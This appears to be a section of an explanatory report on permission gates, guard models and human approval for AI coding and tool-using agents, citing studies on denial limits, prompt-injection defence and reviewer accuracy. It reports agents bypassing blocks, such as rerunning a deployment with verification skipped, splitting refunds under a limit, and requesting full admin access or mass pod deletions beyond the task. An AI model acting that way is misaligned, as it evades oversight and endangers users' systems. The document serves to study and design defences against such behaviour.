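After blocking an action, auto mode normally lets the agent continue. The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says the agent therefore needs a single retry after a false block, and usually finds another way.

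After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, for instance because a script started the session, Claude Code ends the process.

A limit is necessary because every new attempt gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes k attempts at the same harmful result, and the gate misses each with probability m. If the errors are independent, then:

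Chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With auto mode's March miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one dangerous attempt gets through is 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and 98% for twenty, assuming the attempts are independent. The real increase is probably smaller, because a classifier that blocks one dangerous deletion will often block a slightly different version of it.

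Scattered false blocks rarely trigger either limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked calls to reach twenty false denials. Three denials in a row usually mean the agent keeps retrying something it was denied or the classifier keeps making the same mistake. In either case, a person should look at the session.

Codex also returns a reason with each denial and stops the run after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 720 requests that reached its reviewer:

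| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it, and the agent continued by a safer path | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. These counts show how much less often Codex interrupts people, but not how many of the seven denials were correct or how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

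### Refusing or revising

Halting is especially wasteful when a task is legitimate but contains a harmful instruction, as in most prompt injections. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard model called Tri-Guard to separate such tasks from wholly harmful ones. Tri-Guard examines each plan and proposed action before the tool runs, and returns one of three verdicts:

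- Proceed: the action runs.
- Update: the agent receives written feedback and revises its plan, and Tri-Guard checks the new version. The agent can revise up to three times.
- Refuse: the agent writes a refusal and the run ends.

The researchers built the training data from 5,288 recorded agent runs. They labelled a run "update" if an injection had diverted a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the user had asked for something harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis and a verdict for each run, and the researchers discarded any analysis whose verdict disagreed with their label. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on the resulting data.

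The main test used Agent Security Bench. It paired 51 legitimate tasks with 40 instructions from attackers, which appeared either in the user's request or in the result of a tool call. The table gives averages over four agents and both kinds of attack.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
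| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model stopped more attacks than Tri-Guard, largely by rejecting whole tasks. Training it to ask for revisions raised task completion by 42 percentage points and the attack success rate by about 5 points. This trade-off may be acceptable for an agent that books meetings but not for one that moves money.

Of 1,885 update verdicts, 93.4% led to a final verdict after one more revision, and only 2.5% reached the revision limit.

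The gain in task completion depended heavily on the agent. When the attack came through a tool result, Tri-Guard raised completion from 1.6% to 61.6% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 70.4% to 72.8% for GPT-5.1, which already ignored most of the planted instructions. Tri-Guard still cut successful attacks on GPT-5.1 from 27.4% to 11.4%. The test used only two of the benchmark's five ways of phrasing an attack, so other phrasings might give different results.

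### Retries for ordinary mistakes

Feedback can also correct an agent's unintentional errors. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guardian Agent Bench* with 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, a tool works incorrectly, for example by returning an error, incomplete data or a planted instruction. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

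Before each step, one guardrail checks for invalid arguments, required tools that the agent has skipped, and irrelevant or redundant calls. If any check fails, the agent gets one message listing all the problems and can retry up to twice. If the fault remains, the guardrail blocks the call permanently, alerts a person, and sends them the full session history and all the feedback so far.

Without the guardrail, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With it, the agent passed 30 of the 151 it had failed (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed (0.5%). Across six models, the guardrail raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points and helped less than the guardrail for every model.

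The 0.5% that Naik and colleagues call a false-positive rate is the share of scenarios that failed because of the guardrail, not the share of calls it wrongly blocked. If the guardrail blocked a correct call and the agent recovered, the scenario still counted as a pass. Some of the 30 recoveries may be luck, because agents' choices vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the guardrail, helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrail may have scored better because the same model judged what counted as a correct call.

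The checks also test whether an agent uses its tools correctly, not whether it does harm. An agent that forgot an argument in a tool call usually has no reason to resist the correction.

### Whether the reason makes the next attempt safer

An agent may change its plan after a warning without making the plan any safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied this in November with guardrails that use a model to forecast an action's consequences. They compared three arrangements:

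- No forecast.
- Optional advice: the agent can request a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- An enforced gate: the software blocks an action with a bad forecast, returns feedback to the agent and checks each revision.

Four agents worked through simulated household tasks and digital workflows with rules about tools and data. The table gives the workflow results, scored from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent followed the rules.

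| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

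In these workflows, the gate made all four agents safer, but two of them completed noticeably less work. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without a forecast. Results were worse on the household tasks, where the share of tasks finished with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

Optional advice did little to improve safety. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of the workflows and then changed their next action about nine times in ten. But they changed unsafe actions to safe ones at a recorded rate of only 0% to 20%, depending on the agent.

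Zhao and colleagues then altered the gate's feedback to Qwen3.5-27B. In one version, they kept the gate's verdicts but replaced its explanations with unrelated text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points compared with the normal gate, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. For this agent, the protection seems to have come from the block itself, and the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its work. This may also explain why Tri-Guard's feedback raised task completion so much.

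Another version reversed the forecasts, so the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score reported without a completion score can make a broken gate look effective.

The researchers also tried running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and basing the feedback on the real outcome. The agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, both slightly lower than with the ordinary gate. It could still break a rule several steps after an action that had tested as safe.

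### When an agent treats a block as an obstacle

An agent that tries again may look for a safer way to do the task or for another way to do what the gate blocked. Trębacz and colleagues write that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". This pressure is one reason OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate model. OpenAI also monitors whether Codex tries to game the reviewer.

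In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

Telling an agent why an action was denied can help it get around the denial. For example, an agent that learns the shop's refund limit is $75 may split a larger refund into smaller ones. Hiding the reason is a poor remedy, because agents finish less work when the explanation is useless. The gate can safely disclose the limit if it keeps a running total of refunds for each order, since it can then block an agent that tries to split one. The denial message can say that refunds on the order may not total more than $75 without approval, so that a cooperative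 agent knows not to try.

A model may ignore auto mode's instruction not to work around a block, as it may ignore any instruction. The denial limits are a backstop, but they count only attempts that the classifier catches, so a workaround that passes the gate or never reaches one does not count toward them.

### How well people catch dangerous actions

When auto mode reaches a denial limit, it hands a suspicious session to a person. This adds safety only if the person reads the next request carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But many people clearly want fewer prompts, since by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell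 commands run without a prompt.

Trębacz and colleagues suggest that people approve commands they don't understand because they are tired, lack expertise, or both. Sending fewer approval prompts helps with tiredness but not with a lack of expertise.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The study changed only the text of one permission prompt, so the dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

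Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval did them no harm. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the study, so the comparison covers only how often each let dangerous ones through.

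The gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large to result from these weaknesses alone, but the study provides little evidence about experienced engineers who carefully review every command. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for such users. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the testers in the other study, these users were working on their own projects. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits, and the sample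 excluded anything the safety system missed.

None of this measures how people respond to a rare request that a gate has already marked as suspicious. They may pay more attention to it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they evidently read many of the plans. A reviewer like Codex's, which reduces 720 requests to 3, also leaves people more time for each one. Rarity alone is unlikely to be enough, though, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

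### What a request for approval should show

Auto mode caught two incidents inside Anthropic that show how little a person can learn from reading a command they have to approve. In one, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the other, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

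A user who saw only the cloud role's name might well have approved it. A user would be much less likely to approve it by mistake if the prompt read "You asked for read-only billing access. This grants full control of the account."

For the letter to Ms Ortega, a useful request might contain the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the action would do | Email Ms Ortega a file that includes a medical report on the other driver |
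| What the user asked for | "Let Ms Ortega know that we've turned down her claim" |
| Why the gate blocked it | Ms Ortega may not receive the other driver's medical records |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, once the email has gone |
| What the agent has already tried | One earlier email with the same report, also blocked |
| What else the agent could do | Send the refusal letter without the report |

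Showing the user's words next to the action's effect helps a hurried reviewer avoid a common mistake of auto mode's classifier, which is to treat a loosely related approval as consent. The request should also include earlier attempts, because an action that looks reasonable alone may be the fourth try at something the gate has denied three times. GuardianAgentBench's alert includes the complete history, but a tired reviewer needs a short summary first.

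The facts in an approval request should come from the gate or the harness, because an agent that writes its own request can present a deletion as a routine clean-up. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from its classifier for the same reason. The approval card designed by Irshad and colleagues takes its details directly from the web form. Anthropic's tester study did not compare prompt designs, so it can't show how many more dangerous commands people would stop with a better prompt.

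The request also has to go to someone with the authority to grant it. The claims handler can confirm that the letter should go out today, but can't sign for the supervisor or waive the other driver's privacy. An "approve" button for either would let the handler override a rule they have no power to change. The software should ask the supervisor for the missing signature and, for the medical report, let the handler only remove it or cancel the email.
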